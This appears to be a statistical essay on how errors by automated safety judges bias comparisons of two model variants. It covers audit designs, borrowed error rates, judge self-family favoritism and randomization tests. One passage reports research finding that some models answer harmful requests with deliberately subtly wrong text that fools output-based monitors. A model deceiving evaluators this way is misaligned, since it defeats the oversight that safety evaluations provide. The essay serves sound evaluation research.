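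*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) derives a limit on what better weighting can achieve. With unlimited judged responses and the best weight, a judge multiplies the effective number of human labels by 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between judged and true labels. The paper's main result is that this factor cannot exceed two if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, which in a safety evaluation means that the judge errs at least as often as the model causes harm.

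If the judge's errors (false alarms and misses) are at least as numerous as the harms (correct flags and misses), then false alarms are at least as numerous as correct flags, because misses count in both totals. At most half the flags are then right. For yes-or-no labels, ρ² cannot be larger than the share of flags that are right, so it is at most one half, and the factor is at most two. B meets this condition, with 29 false alarms against 21 correct flags, and its factor is 1.5. A doesn't, and its factor is 2.1.

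Dorner and colleagues found that automated judges cut the number of human labels needed by more than half only when leading models judged much weaker ones. This limit will probably apply to many safety evaluations, because a well-trained model rarely causes harm, and a judge must almost never flag harmless responses if it is to be wrong even less often. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared automated judges with workers' own ratings and found that adding the judges' scores typically left the spread of the estimates unchanged. The scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in the ratings, so even ideal weighting could have reduced the spread by at most 4.3%.

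Dorner and colleagues also show that, without correction, high agreement with human labels guarantees little. Their bound matches the minimum accuracy from the worst-case analysis. For a three-point gap, the judge would have to agree with the truth on more than 98.5% of each model's responses to guarantee the correct ranking.

### Looking for missed harms

Most of the labels in a random audit go to responses about which there is little doubt. About four of B's 1,000 responses are harmful ones that the judge missed, and an audit of 300 has roughly a one-in-four chance of including none of them.

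Checking only the flagged responses takes fewer human labels but leaves out the harmful responses the judge missed. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) illustrates the problem with a language model that labelled 35,618 job postings as remote or not, in order to estimate how much more remote jobs pay. The model's false-alarm rate was below 1% in every group of postings, so a check of the flagged ones would have found hardly anything wrong. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those paid about 8% more than comparable ones it caught. As a result, the estimated pay gap was nearly 40% too small. The label in that study defined the treatment, not the outcome, so the size of the bias does not carry over to a safety evaluation, but checking only flagged responses would still hide the judge's misses.

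Farahat recommends sampling flagged and unflagged items separately. In the running example, people could read all the flagged responses, 80 from A and 50 from B, and use the rest of the 300 labels per variant on a random sample of the unflagged ones. Each variant's estimated harm rate is then the number of confirmed harms plus the estimated number of harms the judge missed, divided by 1,000. This estimate is also unbiased whatever errors the judge makes, and it is much more precise.

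| Use of 300 human labels per variant | Standard error of the difference (points) |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction, separate for each variant | 2.26 |
| Human labels alone | 1.64 |
| Random audit, judge at full weight | 1.56 |
| Random audit, judge at the best weight | 1.35 |
| All flagged responses and a random sample of the rest | 1.10 |
| For comparison: people label all 1,000 | 0.90 |

With a standard error of 1.10 points, the study has about 92% power to detect the true gap of 3.7 points. The test on the uncorrected flags has 78% power because it includes the false alarms that the human readers remove.

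These standard errors are less trustworthy when misses are very rare. The sample of 250 unflagged responses from B would contain only one missed harm on average. If it contained none, the usual formula would put the uncertainty about misses at zero. An exact calculation avoids this mistake by showing that up to nine misses could plausibly remain among all 950 unflagged responses. B would then have at most 30 harms, against at least 52 confirmed for A, and the difference would still be significant.

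Readers should also not know which variant wrote a response or whether the judge flagged it. In Farahat's study, a reader's decisions about which jobs were remote varied with pay about three times as steeply when the reader could see the salary as when they could not, though Farahat calls this evidence suggestive.

### Borrowed error rates

Auditing both variants requires new human labels for every new model. To avoid this, developers might measure the judge's error rates on the current model and apply them to the next one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines how inaccurate the resulting estimates can be.

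With shared error rates, the Rogan-Gladen correction for a comparison reduces to

corrected difference = judged difference / J.

The correction magnifies the judged difference but cannot reverse its sign, so if the judge ranks the wrong model higher, the corrected estimate does too, by a larger margin. Fiedler shows that this holds for any estimator that uses error rates measured on another model. PPI++ with a shared calibration set becomes the Rogan-Gladen correction, because 1/J is the only weight that removes the bias.

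Fiedler first simulated two models whose true accuracies differed by five points. In one series, the judge's overall quality varied, but J was always 0.05 higher for the second model. Confidence intervals from shared calibration contained the true difference too rarely even at moderate J, and coverage worsened as J fell. In the other series, J was 0.3 for the first model and up to 0.3 higher for the second. At the largest gap, the shared correction was further from the truth than the uncorrected estimate. PPI++ with separate calibration for each model stayed close to the intended 95% coverage throughout.

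Fiedler then compared two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on four subjects from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The judge read each model's reasoning, without the final answer, and decided whether it led to the correct choice. The true labels came from the answer key. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. For the shared correction, Fiedler measured the judge's error rates on Qwen and applied them to both models, as a developer might when comparing an existing model with a new one. The table shows the results in percentage points with Mistral Large as the judge, and positive numbers favor Gemma.

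| Subject | True difference | Uncorrected | Shared Rogan-Gladen | Separate Rogan-Gladen | Separate PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.7 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.2 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | −13.0 | +1.1 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | −7.3 | +4.7 |

In biology, the judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, and it accepted more than 60% of each model's incorrect answers. J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. The uncorrected comparison therefore favored Qwen by 12.7 points, although Gemma was better. Dividing by Qwen's J increased that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points in Qwen's favor. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also wrongly favored Qwen, by 11.5 points before the correction and 21.8 after it.

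Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections avoided the confident mistake, but the interval in biology ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the sign right but overestimated Gemma's lead, and its interval of 9.0 to 19.5 points excluded the true value. Fiedler takes this to mean that no method is reliable with such a poor judge. The way the questions were divided may explain the error better. When J is near zero, PPI++ relies mostly on the calibration labels, and Gemma may have had an unusually large lead on the calibration questions. These questions were the same for both judges, and PPI++ estimated a lead of 13 to 15 points with each.

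Fiedler recommends that evaluators report J for each model, and the difference in J between the models, with confidence intervals. Evaluators could see a clear warning in these figures for biology but not for mathematics. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a confident lead when the models were practically equal. The uncorrected result for law looks excellent only because the judge overestimated both models by nearly 40 points.

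The judges in this study had values of J between 0.09 and 0.67, and most of the safety judges in the earlier audits did better. With the running example's judge, which has a J of 0.82, the correction would enlarge a judged difference by only a fifth. But using error rates measured on one variant to correct the other would still be risky when harms are rare. If the developer used A's false-alarm rate of 3% for B and B's true rate was 4%, B's corrected harm rate would be too high by about 1.2 points (the 1-point error times the 97.6% of B's responses that are safe, divided by J). That is a third of the true gap between the variants. If B's sensitivity differed from A's by ten points instead, the corrected rate would be off by only 0.3 points.

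### The price of checking that the errors are equal

A developer could try to justify borrowed error rates by first showing that the judge's false-alarm rates are the same for both variants. To estimate the gap between two false-alarm rates f to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, people would have to label about

2 × f(1 − f) × 1.96² / 0.01²

safe responses from each variant. At a rate of 3%, this is about 2,200 per variant, more than twice as many responses as the running example contains. It would be cheaper to have people label the whole experiment and do without the judge. The number falls to about 760 if the false-alarm rate is 1% and rises to about 6,900 if it is 10%.

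Finding no significant difference in a smaller check is very weak evidence that the judge's error rates are equal for the two variants. The random audit of 300 responses per variant would measure the gap in false-alarm rates only to within 2.8 points, which is enough to shift a corrected harm rate by more than three points. It would measure the gap in sensitivity only to within about 31 points, because it would include only about 18 harmful responses from A and 7 from B.

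For a single comparison, the same human labels are more useful for auditing both variants, which estimates the difference in harm without requiring equal error rates. A large check could be worthwhile if the developer planned to use one judge for many later comparisons. Fiedler suggests sharing calibration this way once a judge has proved stable for a particular set of models. Each new model would still need to be checked, since the judge's errors on its responses are unknown until people have read some of those responses.

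## Do judges make the same errors on both variants?

Treating the judge's errors as random, or correcting for them with borrowed error rates, works only if the judge errs at the same rates on A and B. We cannot tell from the flag counts whether it does.

In the running example, a judge with 85% sensitivity and a 3% false-alarm rate on both variants turned harm rates of 6.1% and 2.4% into flag rates of 8% and 5%. Suppose instead that the judge has the same sensitivity but wrongly flags about 5% of A's safe responses and 2% of B's. Two equally harmful models, each with a harm rate of about 3.7%, would then produce the same flag rates.

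| | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 31 | 31 |
| Harmful, missed | 6 | 6 |
| Safe, flagged | 49 | 19 |
| Safe, passed | 914 | 944 |
| Total flags | 80 | 50 |

This judge is 96.0% accurate, against 96.5% for the judge with equal errors, so its accuracy doesn't indicate a problem either. Unequal errors can also hide a real improvement. If the true harm rates were 6.1% for A and 2.4% for B, but the judge's false-alarm rates were 3% on A and 6% on B, both flag rates would be about 8%.

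### More data makes unequal errors worse

For two variants with the same harm rate h,

judged difference = (1 − h) × gap in false-alarm rates + h × gap in sensitivity.

At a harm rate of 3%, a one-point difference between the variants in the judge's false-alarm rate shifts the comparison by 0.97 points. The difference in sensitivity would have to be 32 points to shift it as much. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), which models comparisons of a new system version with a control, notes that dividing by J cannot correct for such differences, because they do more than rescale the effect.

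Suppose 3% of each variant's responses are harmful, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 on both variants but false-alarm rates of 4% on A and 3% on B. The expected flag rates are then 6.4% for A and 5.5% for B. A test at the 5% level therefore declares a difference in much more than the intended 5% of studies, even though the variants are equally harmful.

| Conversations per variant | Chance of declaring a difference | Largest gap in false-alarm rates that keeps this chance below 10% |
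|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15% | 0.7 points |
| 10,000 | 83% | 0.2 points |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 0.07 points |

Nearly all of these false verdicts favor B. As with the non-inferiority test, a larger sample only measures the wrong difference more precisely.

The last column suggests a rule of thumb for sample sizes that give an 80% chance of detecting a given judged difference. To keep false verdicts under 10%, the gap between the judge's false-alarm rates on the two variants must stay below about a quarter of that difference. Detecting a small improvement therefore requires nearly equal false-alarm rates.

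### A judge's accuracy can depend on the model it judges

Fiedler's comparison of Gemma and Qwen already showed one case of unequal errors, with a J of 0.09 on one model and 0.38 on the other. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) looked for the same problem in safety judges. The researchers put 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection, to four open-weight models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, using five methods of eliciting harmful responses. People rated 6,642 of the responses on a five-point scale, where 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers compared these ratings with the verdicts of four automated judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier.

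They measured accuracy on 2,746 responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for every combination of model and method. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a figure caption, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Accuracy also varied by model. On direct requests, the HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. In a balanced sample, J is twice the accuracy minus one, so these accuracies give J values of −0.10 and 0.16. A negative J means that the judge flagged harmless responses more often than harmful ones.

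That 13-point gap is less certain than it looks. Each combination of model and method averaged about 137 responses, so the margin of error on a difference between two of them is roughly 12 points, and the paper picks out this gap from many possible comparisons. The broader finding, that accuracy was poor and uneven, is based on much more data.

The main caveat is that, to save effort, the researchers had people label only the responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. This left out most of the plain refusals, which any judge gets right, and kept the harmless responses that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged. A judge can do badly on these and still be useful. If StrongREJECT wrongly flags 2% of safe responses, and a second judge wrongly flags 60% of those but only 1% of the rest, the second judge's false-alarm rate would be 60% in a sample like this one and about 2.2% across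 all safe responses. The study's accuracy figures therefore do not describe ordinary traffic, or even all the responses to the 100 requests.

People rated 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses as harmful and the other 5,205 as harmless. The paper reports these as 78% and 22%, but the percentages appear to be swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. If so, nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's flags were false alarms.

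In one case from the study, unequal errors changed a ranking. The researchers corrected each elicitation method's success rate by multiplying it by the share of its flagged responses that people had confirmed as harmful. In the example they highlight, the method with the highest uncorrected rate had the lowest corrected one. This is partly due to a common scoring rule, which counts a request as a success if the judge flags any of the responses to it. With 100 responses per request, a false-alarm rate of 1% per response produces at least one false alarm for 63% of requests, and a rate of 0.5% does so for 39%. A difference of half a percentage point per response therefore becomes a difference of 24 percentage points per request. Evaluators comparing two variants should avoid this rule or have people confirm the flags.

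### Apologies, storytelling and answers that only sound harmful

Judges could err at different rates on the two variants because they respond to features of the text unrelated to harm. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested this with 11 judges and 4,606 responses to safety-related prompts. They showed each judge two copies of the same response, one with an apology added at the start, and asked which was safer. The right answer was always a tie. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the share of comparisons that the apologetic copy won exceeded the share it lost by 97 percentage points. Most of the other judges also preferred the apology, but Command R preferred the copy without it, and Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

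In a more realistic test, the judges compared responses from two different models, and the researchers added the apology to every response from one of them. This moved that model's win rate by more than 2 points for nine of the 11 judges, and by 15 points for GPT-4 Turbo. Rewording responses to make them longer moved it by less than 2.5 points. The order of the two responses had a larger effect, up to 29 points. Showing each pair in both orders cancels the order effect but not the effect of the apology, which stays with one model's responses.

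Random errors behaved differently in their repeated runs. When GPT-4 Turbo judged the same pairs again, 5.7% of its votes changed, but the win rate moved by only half a point because the changes mostly canceled out.

Two real variants would differ less than this. If B apologized in 10 percentage points more of its responses than A, and the effect were proportional, a 15-point shift would become 1.5 points. The judges tested all date from 2024 or earlier, and they chose between two responses, whereas the judge in the running example labels one at a time.

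Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested judges that label single responses. They took 100 responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, as a news report and as a story. People who labelled the rewritten versions agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time, so the harm had not changed. The table compares the judges' errors on the original responses and on the stories.

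| Judge | Harmful responses missed, original | Missed, as a story | Safe responses flagged, original | Flagged, as a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

The paper emphasizes the 24-point rise in HarmBench's misses, but the last two columns matter more when harms are rare. Suppose that B told stories, A did not, and both caused harm in 3% of conversations. If these error rates carried over, HarmBench would flag B about 8.5 points less often than A, and 7.8 of those points would come from the drop in false alarms. With only 50 safe responses, however, that drop is just four labels and could easily be due to chance, while the rise in misses is 12 labels and is unlikely to be.

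A response can also be less harmful than it looks. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models answer harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but is subtly wrong, and therefore harmless in practice. These answers fooled every output-based monitor tested, but simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations detected them reliably. The frequency of such answers varied unpredictably, even between models of the same family. If B gave them and A did not, the judge's false-alarm rate would be higher on B, and B would look more harmful than it is.

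Whether such a flag is an error depends on the standard the study uses. The raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged whether the model had complied with the request, not whether its instructions would work, so they would have counted many of these answers as harmful. The same judge could have equal error rates on the two variants under one standard and unequal rates under the other, so the evaluator has to choose the standard before measuring the judge's errors.

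A change of policy creates a similar problem. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges new information about a case or a new definition of safety. The judges were generally unlikely to change their verdicts if the new material conflicted with what they already tended to treat as unsafe. If a developer decides that B may discuss a topic that A refused, and writes this into the judge's instructions, the judge may keep flagging B's answers. Those flags would be false alarms under the new policy, and almost all would fall on B.

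### Judges and models of the same family

A judge might also favor models from its own family. This is hard to measure, because that family's responses may actually be better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families compare responses from the same four families on 194 prompts, for 9,312 judgments in total. The judges and the writers were different-sized models, so no judge saw its own text.

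Awuni and colleagues held the writer fixed and compared the judges, checking whether a family's responses got more support from its own judge than from the other three. The more obvious measure takes one judge and subtracts its support for other families from its support for its own, but this difference closely followed the quality of the responses, with a correlation of 0.95. Qwen's responses were the best of the four and Yi's the worst, and the measure made Qwen's judge look heavily biased, at 16 points, and Yi's not at all.

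| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

All four judges favored text from their own model family, and adjusting for human preferences did not reduce the effect. Familiarity may explain much of it. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it per token, and adjusting for predictability cut the estimated effect by 61%. The judges assessed general quality, not safety, so the effect may be a different size when they assess harm.

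Hiding the models' names would not stop judges from favoring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it, and hiding who wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias.

Studies of safety judges have found less evidence that judges favor their own model families. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark that used several current frontier models as judges, found no strong tendency for judges to report fewer failures for their own families. As described, though, its check compares one judge's failure rates across families, a comparison that Awuni and colleagues showed to be misleading. A judge could favor its own family and still report more failures for it if those models did fail more often.

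*MHSafeEval* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a Google model, to recheck harm labels that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had assigned in simulated mental-health counseling. The two judges agreed on 60% of the verdicts about an OpenAI counselor and 62% of those about a Google one. The researchers took this as evidence against favoritism, which they expected to raise agreement on OpenAI's models. But it seems that favoritism would lower agreement, because the outside judge would flag harmful responses that the favoring judge excused. More worryingly, agreement ranged from 41% to 62% across the eight counselors. Differences in how often the counselors caused harm could explain part of that range, but agreement this low gives little reason to assume that a judge makes the same errors on both variants.

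Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 errors in records of AI agents working with patient files. Six judges caught errors by agents of their own family about 10 percentage points less often than errors by other agents. The gap looked like favoritism, but it disappeared once Ghafouri accounted for the type of error. A comparison between the agents would still be invalid, because the judge must catch the same share of each variant's harms. The judges caught 99% of the errors in which the agent had swapped units and 49% of those in which it had reported a value that contradicted the record. If one variant made only the first kind of error and the other made equally many of the second, their flag rates would be very different.

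Ghafouri also found that judges flagged more than half of the correct records when they saw only the agent's final answer, but 6% to 8% when they saw the full record of actions and data. The gap between the two variants' false-alarm rates can't be larger than the higher rate, so giving the judge better evidence limits how unequal those rates can be.

### Panels of judges share mistakes

Another common remedy is to let several judges vote, which works well if their errors are independent. Suppose three judges each have false-alarm rates of 4% on A and 3% on B. The majority raises a false alarm only when at least two judges are wrong about the same response, so its rates fall to 0.47% and 0.26%. The gap shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.2. If the judges always err on the same responses, voting changes nothing. If half of each judge's false alarms are common to all three, the gap is still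 0.55 points.

Real judges share many of their mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three current language-model judges with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing text. On the 84 graded-scale verdicts where Jev was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if errors were independent. Voting did not significantly outperform the most accurate single judge on any set of tasks. The judges scored essays, dialogues and assistant replies, not safety cases. Human raters had also disagreed about most of the items that Jev got confidently wrong, so some of these shared mistakes may be matters of opinion.

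The same pattern appeared in safety work. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, three of the four judges judged 51% to 59% of responses correctly, but only 17% to 30% of those that all the other judges got wrong. On several requests, the judges almost all agreed and were usually wrong. In Ghafouri's study, the difference between the flag rates for faulty and correct records was 0.81 for the best single judge and only 0.85 for six judges combined.

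A panel does better if its members' biases oppose each other, but someone has to measure those biases before an evaluator can balance them. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant built a panel of three judges, chosen partly because one favored the first response in a pair and another favored the second. It was more robust than a panel of all the large models or one of all the small models, but apologies still affected its judgments.

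Judges also differ in which kind of error they make more often. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human-rights benchmark, the judges Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable responses, while another judge did the opposite. If a developer kept last year's labels for A and used a newer judge for B, the error rates would therefore differ even if both models wrote identical responses. One judge in the study also refused to rule on some responses, disproportionately the violations. Dropping those responses would exclude harmful ones from the comparison, and would exclude more from the variant whose harmful responses were more explicit.

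### Checks that assume equal errors

Benchmark developers often test how much judge errors matter by adding errors at random and recalculating the results. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, did this 10,000 times for 32 models, using error rates estimated from human labels. The errors changed scores by at most 1.5 points, and the riskiest models kept their ranks. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) ran 1,000 similar simulations, and its rankings hardly changed.

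Simulations like these cannot test for unequal errors if they apply the same error rates to every model. They show that a ranking would stay the same under the kind of errors the random-error view already allows. *XL-SafetyBench* acknowledges that its simulations do not rule out systematic bias.

Checking each variant separately is better, but the checks so far have been small. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) is unusually close to the running example because it compares versions of the same models before and after different kinds of safety training. The researchers compared their judge with human labels on 200 responses, spread evenly over three versions. The judge was right on about 93% of them, and 13 of its 14 errors were missed harms. Half of the sampled responses were ones the judge had passed. If those were split evenly among the versions, the audit could measure the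 difference in missed harms between two versions only to within about 16 percentage points. The judge raised one false alarm among 88 safe responses, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 6%, so the audit cannot rule out the differences between versions that matter most.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) argues for this kind of separate check. In one example, a second model confirmed 27 of the 34 responses that an automated scorer had counted under one condition and 7 of the 8 under another. The two shares, 79% and 88%, look similar, but one different label in the smaller group would have lowered the second to 75%. The study also recalculated its comparisons assuming that the rate in each condition could be wrong by up to 5 percentage points. Errors that large could reverse the verdict in the running example, where eight wrong labels are enough to do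 so.

### Are two versions of one model similar enough?

Most of this evidence concerns unrelated models or deliberately exaggerated styles. A developer replacing one version of a model with the next could argue that the two write too similarly for the judge to treat them very differently.

The reply is plausible for some kinds of bias. If both variants belong to the judge's own family, both should be about equally familiar to it, and any favoritism should mostly cancel. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* offers weak support for this. Its judges favored answers from their own family about as much as they favored their own answers, although the family average includes the judges' own answers.

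A judge can still make different errors on two variants that write similarly if they differ in features the judge responds to. Safety training, which is usually the reason for the comparison, changes how a model refuses, apologizes and adds warnings. Answers that only sound harmful varied between models of one family. An update can also change the mix of harms, for example by removing blatant ones and leaving subtle ones. And the more alike the variants are, the smaller the difference in harm is likely to be, so the study needs more data and can tolerate less difference between the judge's errors on the two variants. The argument that similar writing leads to similar errors is therefore more convincing for an update that leaves refusals and policy alone, such as a compressed version of the same model, than for new safety training.

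The easiest way to test whether a judge makes the same errors on both variants is to have a judge from another model family label the same responses. If the two judges find significant differences in opposite directions, at least one of them probably has different error rates on the two variants. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because judges share mistakes. For example, both of Fiedler's judges favored the wrong model in biology.

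A second test needs almost no human labels. The evaluator sends both variants a large number of harmless requests. Nearly every response is safe, so any difference in flag rates is almost entirely a difference in false-alarm rates. If the false-alarm rate is 3%, 10,000 responses per variant measure the gap to within about half a percentage point. A clear gap would be a strong warning that the judge's errors differ between the variants. Finding no gap would be less conclusive, because the refusals and warnings most likely to affect the judge appear in safe responses to dangerous requests and seldom in responses to harmless ones.

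To cover those, the evaluator could adapt the method of Eiras and colleagues and rewrite A's safe responses to dangerous requests in B's style. The judge sees the same content twice, so only the verdicts that change matter. If 2% of them change, about 770 responses are enough to measure the effect of style to within one percentage point. People would need to check that a sample of the rewritten responses are still safe. This test covers only the features that the rewriting reproduces, and the rewriting model may add stylistic features of its own. To find a difference that nobody thought to imitate, people have to read responses from both variants, including about 2,200 safe ones from each, as calculated earlier.

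## What was randomized, and does the test match it?

Even if people corrected every label, the running example's p-value of 0.0065 would be right only if the test reshuffled what the evaluator had randomized. In the example, the evaluator randomly chose which variant answered each conversation, separately for each one. Many evaluations of language models work differently, although the test's arithmetic can be the same.

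| What the evaluator does | Unit | Source of chance | What a rejection means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigns users or conversations to a variant at random | The user or conversation | The assignment | The choice of variant changed at least one label in the study |
| Gives both variants the same prompts | The prompt | The models' sampling of words, and the choice of prompts if it was random | The variants tend to draw different labels on these prompts, or on the prompts they represent |
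| Randomizes only the reading order or the rater | The place in the order, or the rater | The shuffle | The labels depend on which response the judge or rater reads |
| Trains one model with each of two methods | The training run | Differences between runs, which a single run cannot reveal | These two models differ |

### Randomization tests and permutation tests

Statisticians often use the names *randomization test* and *permutation test* interchangeably. Hemerik and Goeman (2019), in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea*, distinguish them: a randomization test relies on the experimenter having assigned treatments at random, while a permutation test relies on random sampling from populations. One of Fisher's examples compares the heights of 100 Englishmen and 100 Frenchmen. Nationality can't be randomly assigned, so reshuffling the labels makes sense only if the men are random samples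 from their populations. If the two populations have the same distribution of heights, every ordering of the 200 heights is then equally likely, a property called *exchangeability*.

The randomization test and the permutation test can give the same p-value but support different conclusions. *A Closer Look at Testing the "No-Treatment-Effect" Hypothesis in a Comparative Experiment* (Lang, 2015) discusses an experiment in which 64 students drove a simulator and a randomly chosen half used a phone while driving. The two p-values agree exactly because every split into halves was equally likely. Rejecting the null hypothesis in the randomization test means concluding that the phone changed the reaction time of at least one of these students. Rejecting it in the permutation test supports a conclusion about the process that produces reaction times, but this requires further assumptions, such as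 that the times are independent and unrelated to who volunteered.

Reshuffling something that nobody randomized can make weak evidence look overwhelming. Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, reanalyzed part of an Australian trial that tested whether patients stayed longer after their hospital ward lost some weekend services. Six wards lost the services in random order, one each month. There are 720 possible orders, and 60 of them gave a difference in average stay at least as large as the real one, so p = 0.083. When Zhang and Zhao instead reshuffled the patients' months of admission or their wards, p was practically zero. Those tests assume that patients from different months or wards are interchangeable, which is doubtful because some diseases are seasonal and each ward has its own specialty. Adjusting the comparison for differences between wards was a valid way to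 get a smaller p-value, 0.004, because the test still reshuffled only the order in which wards lost services.

### Assigning users instead of conversations

The theory of clinical trials carries over directly when conversations are randomly assigned to variants. Random assignment also means that both variants run at the same time. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026) reports a 54-day live test of a design tool, during which an upgrade of the underlying model moved the metrics far more than the change under study did. A developer who ran variant A one month and variant B the next could not have told the two effects apart.

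Developers often assign each user to a single model, so that nobody has to deal with two. This also prevents one model's behavior from affecting the other's results. If B refuses a request, for example, the user might rephrase it in a later conversation, where A answers it. The drawback is that conversations from the same user tend to be similar.

Suppose that the 2,000 conversations came from 200 users with ten each, and that chance assigned 100 users to each variant. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how similar the labels of one user's conversations are. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. At the running example's overall flag rate of 6.5%, a ρ of 0.2 means that if one of a user's conversations draws a flag, each of the others has about a 25% chance of drawing one too. This similarity multiplies the variance of the comparison by the *design effect*,

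1 + (m − 1) × ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8,

where m is the number of conversations per user. The 2,000 conversations are then worth about 714 independent ones. The z-value shrinks from −2.72 to −2.72/√2.8 = −1.63, and p rises from 0.0065 to about 0.10. The 95% confidence interval runs from 6.6 points below A's flag rate to 0.6 points above it. Any ρ above about 0.10 would be enough to make the result non-significant.

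The matching randomization test redraws the assignment of users and moves all ten labels of a user together. Alternatively, the evaluator can calculate a clustered standard error for each variant's flag rate, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for evaluations with groups of related questions:

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

Here n is the number of labels for the variant, s̄ is their average, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different labels from the same user. If a user's labels tend to fall on the same side of the average, the sum is positive and the standard error grows.

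Whether this correction is needed depends on how the researchers sampled and assigned the units, according to a result by Abadie and colleagues cited in *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models. If the evaluator had randomized each of the 2,000 conversations separately, the p-value of 0.0065 would stand however similar the labels on each user's conversations were, provided that nothing carried over from one conversation to another. An evaluator who has to assign users can reduce the loss of precision by recruiting more of them. With two conversations from each of 1,000 users, the design effect would be 1.2 and p about 0.013.

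Clustering also affects estimates of the judge's error rates. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated text classifiers on data where each person had written several texts. The usual formulas gave accurate confidence intervals only with adjustments to both the effective number of texts and the degrees of freedom, which depend on the number of people. Adjusting the degrees of freedom hardly matters with 200 users, but with 14 groups it raises the cut-off for significance from 1.96 to about 2.16.

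An evaluation that finds no harm can also look like stronger evidence than it is. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 prompts without causing harm. AdvBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, has 520, but Kaur's calculation assumes that the prompts are approximately independent. With a design effect of 2.8, the 520 prompts would provide only as much information as about 186 independent ones. By a rough calculation, the model's chance of passing them all without causing harm would then rise from 0.5% to 15%.

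### Both variants answer the same prompts

Many evaluations send the same fixed prompts to both variants, so they don't randomly assign prompts to variants. The evaluator sees both potential outcomes for every prompt, apart from random variation in the wording of the models' responses.

Suppose that each of the 1,000 matched pairs discussed earlier came from giving one prompt to both models, with 60 pairs flagged only for A and 30 only for B. If each model always gives the same response to a given prompt, B draws 30 fewer flags on these prompts, and there is no chance variation to test. McNemar's test would still give p = 0.0016, but that p-value applies to the wider set of prompts the evaluator might have used. It is meaningful only if the 1,000 prompts are something like a random sample from that set.

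If the models generate responses by random sampling, the evaluator can test the hypothesis that A and B are equally likely to draw a flag on each of these prompts. When the responses are independent, swapping the labels A and B within a prompt doesn't change the probability of the data under this hypothesis, so McNemar's test is valid as a permutation test. If the models are equally likely to draw flags on average but differ on individual prompts, the test is conservative, because it overestimates the chance variation and so rejects too rarely.

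Zhang and Zhao warn that unrandomized pairs may differ in ways the analyst overlooks. This risk is smaller here than in medicine because both responses answer the same prompt. The evaluator still has to keep everything else equal, for instance by running both models over the same period and mixing their responses before the judge reads them.

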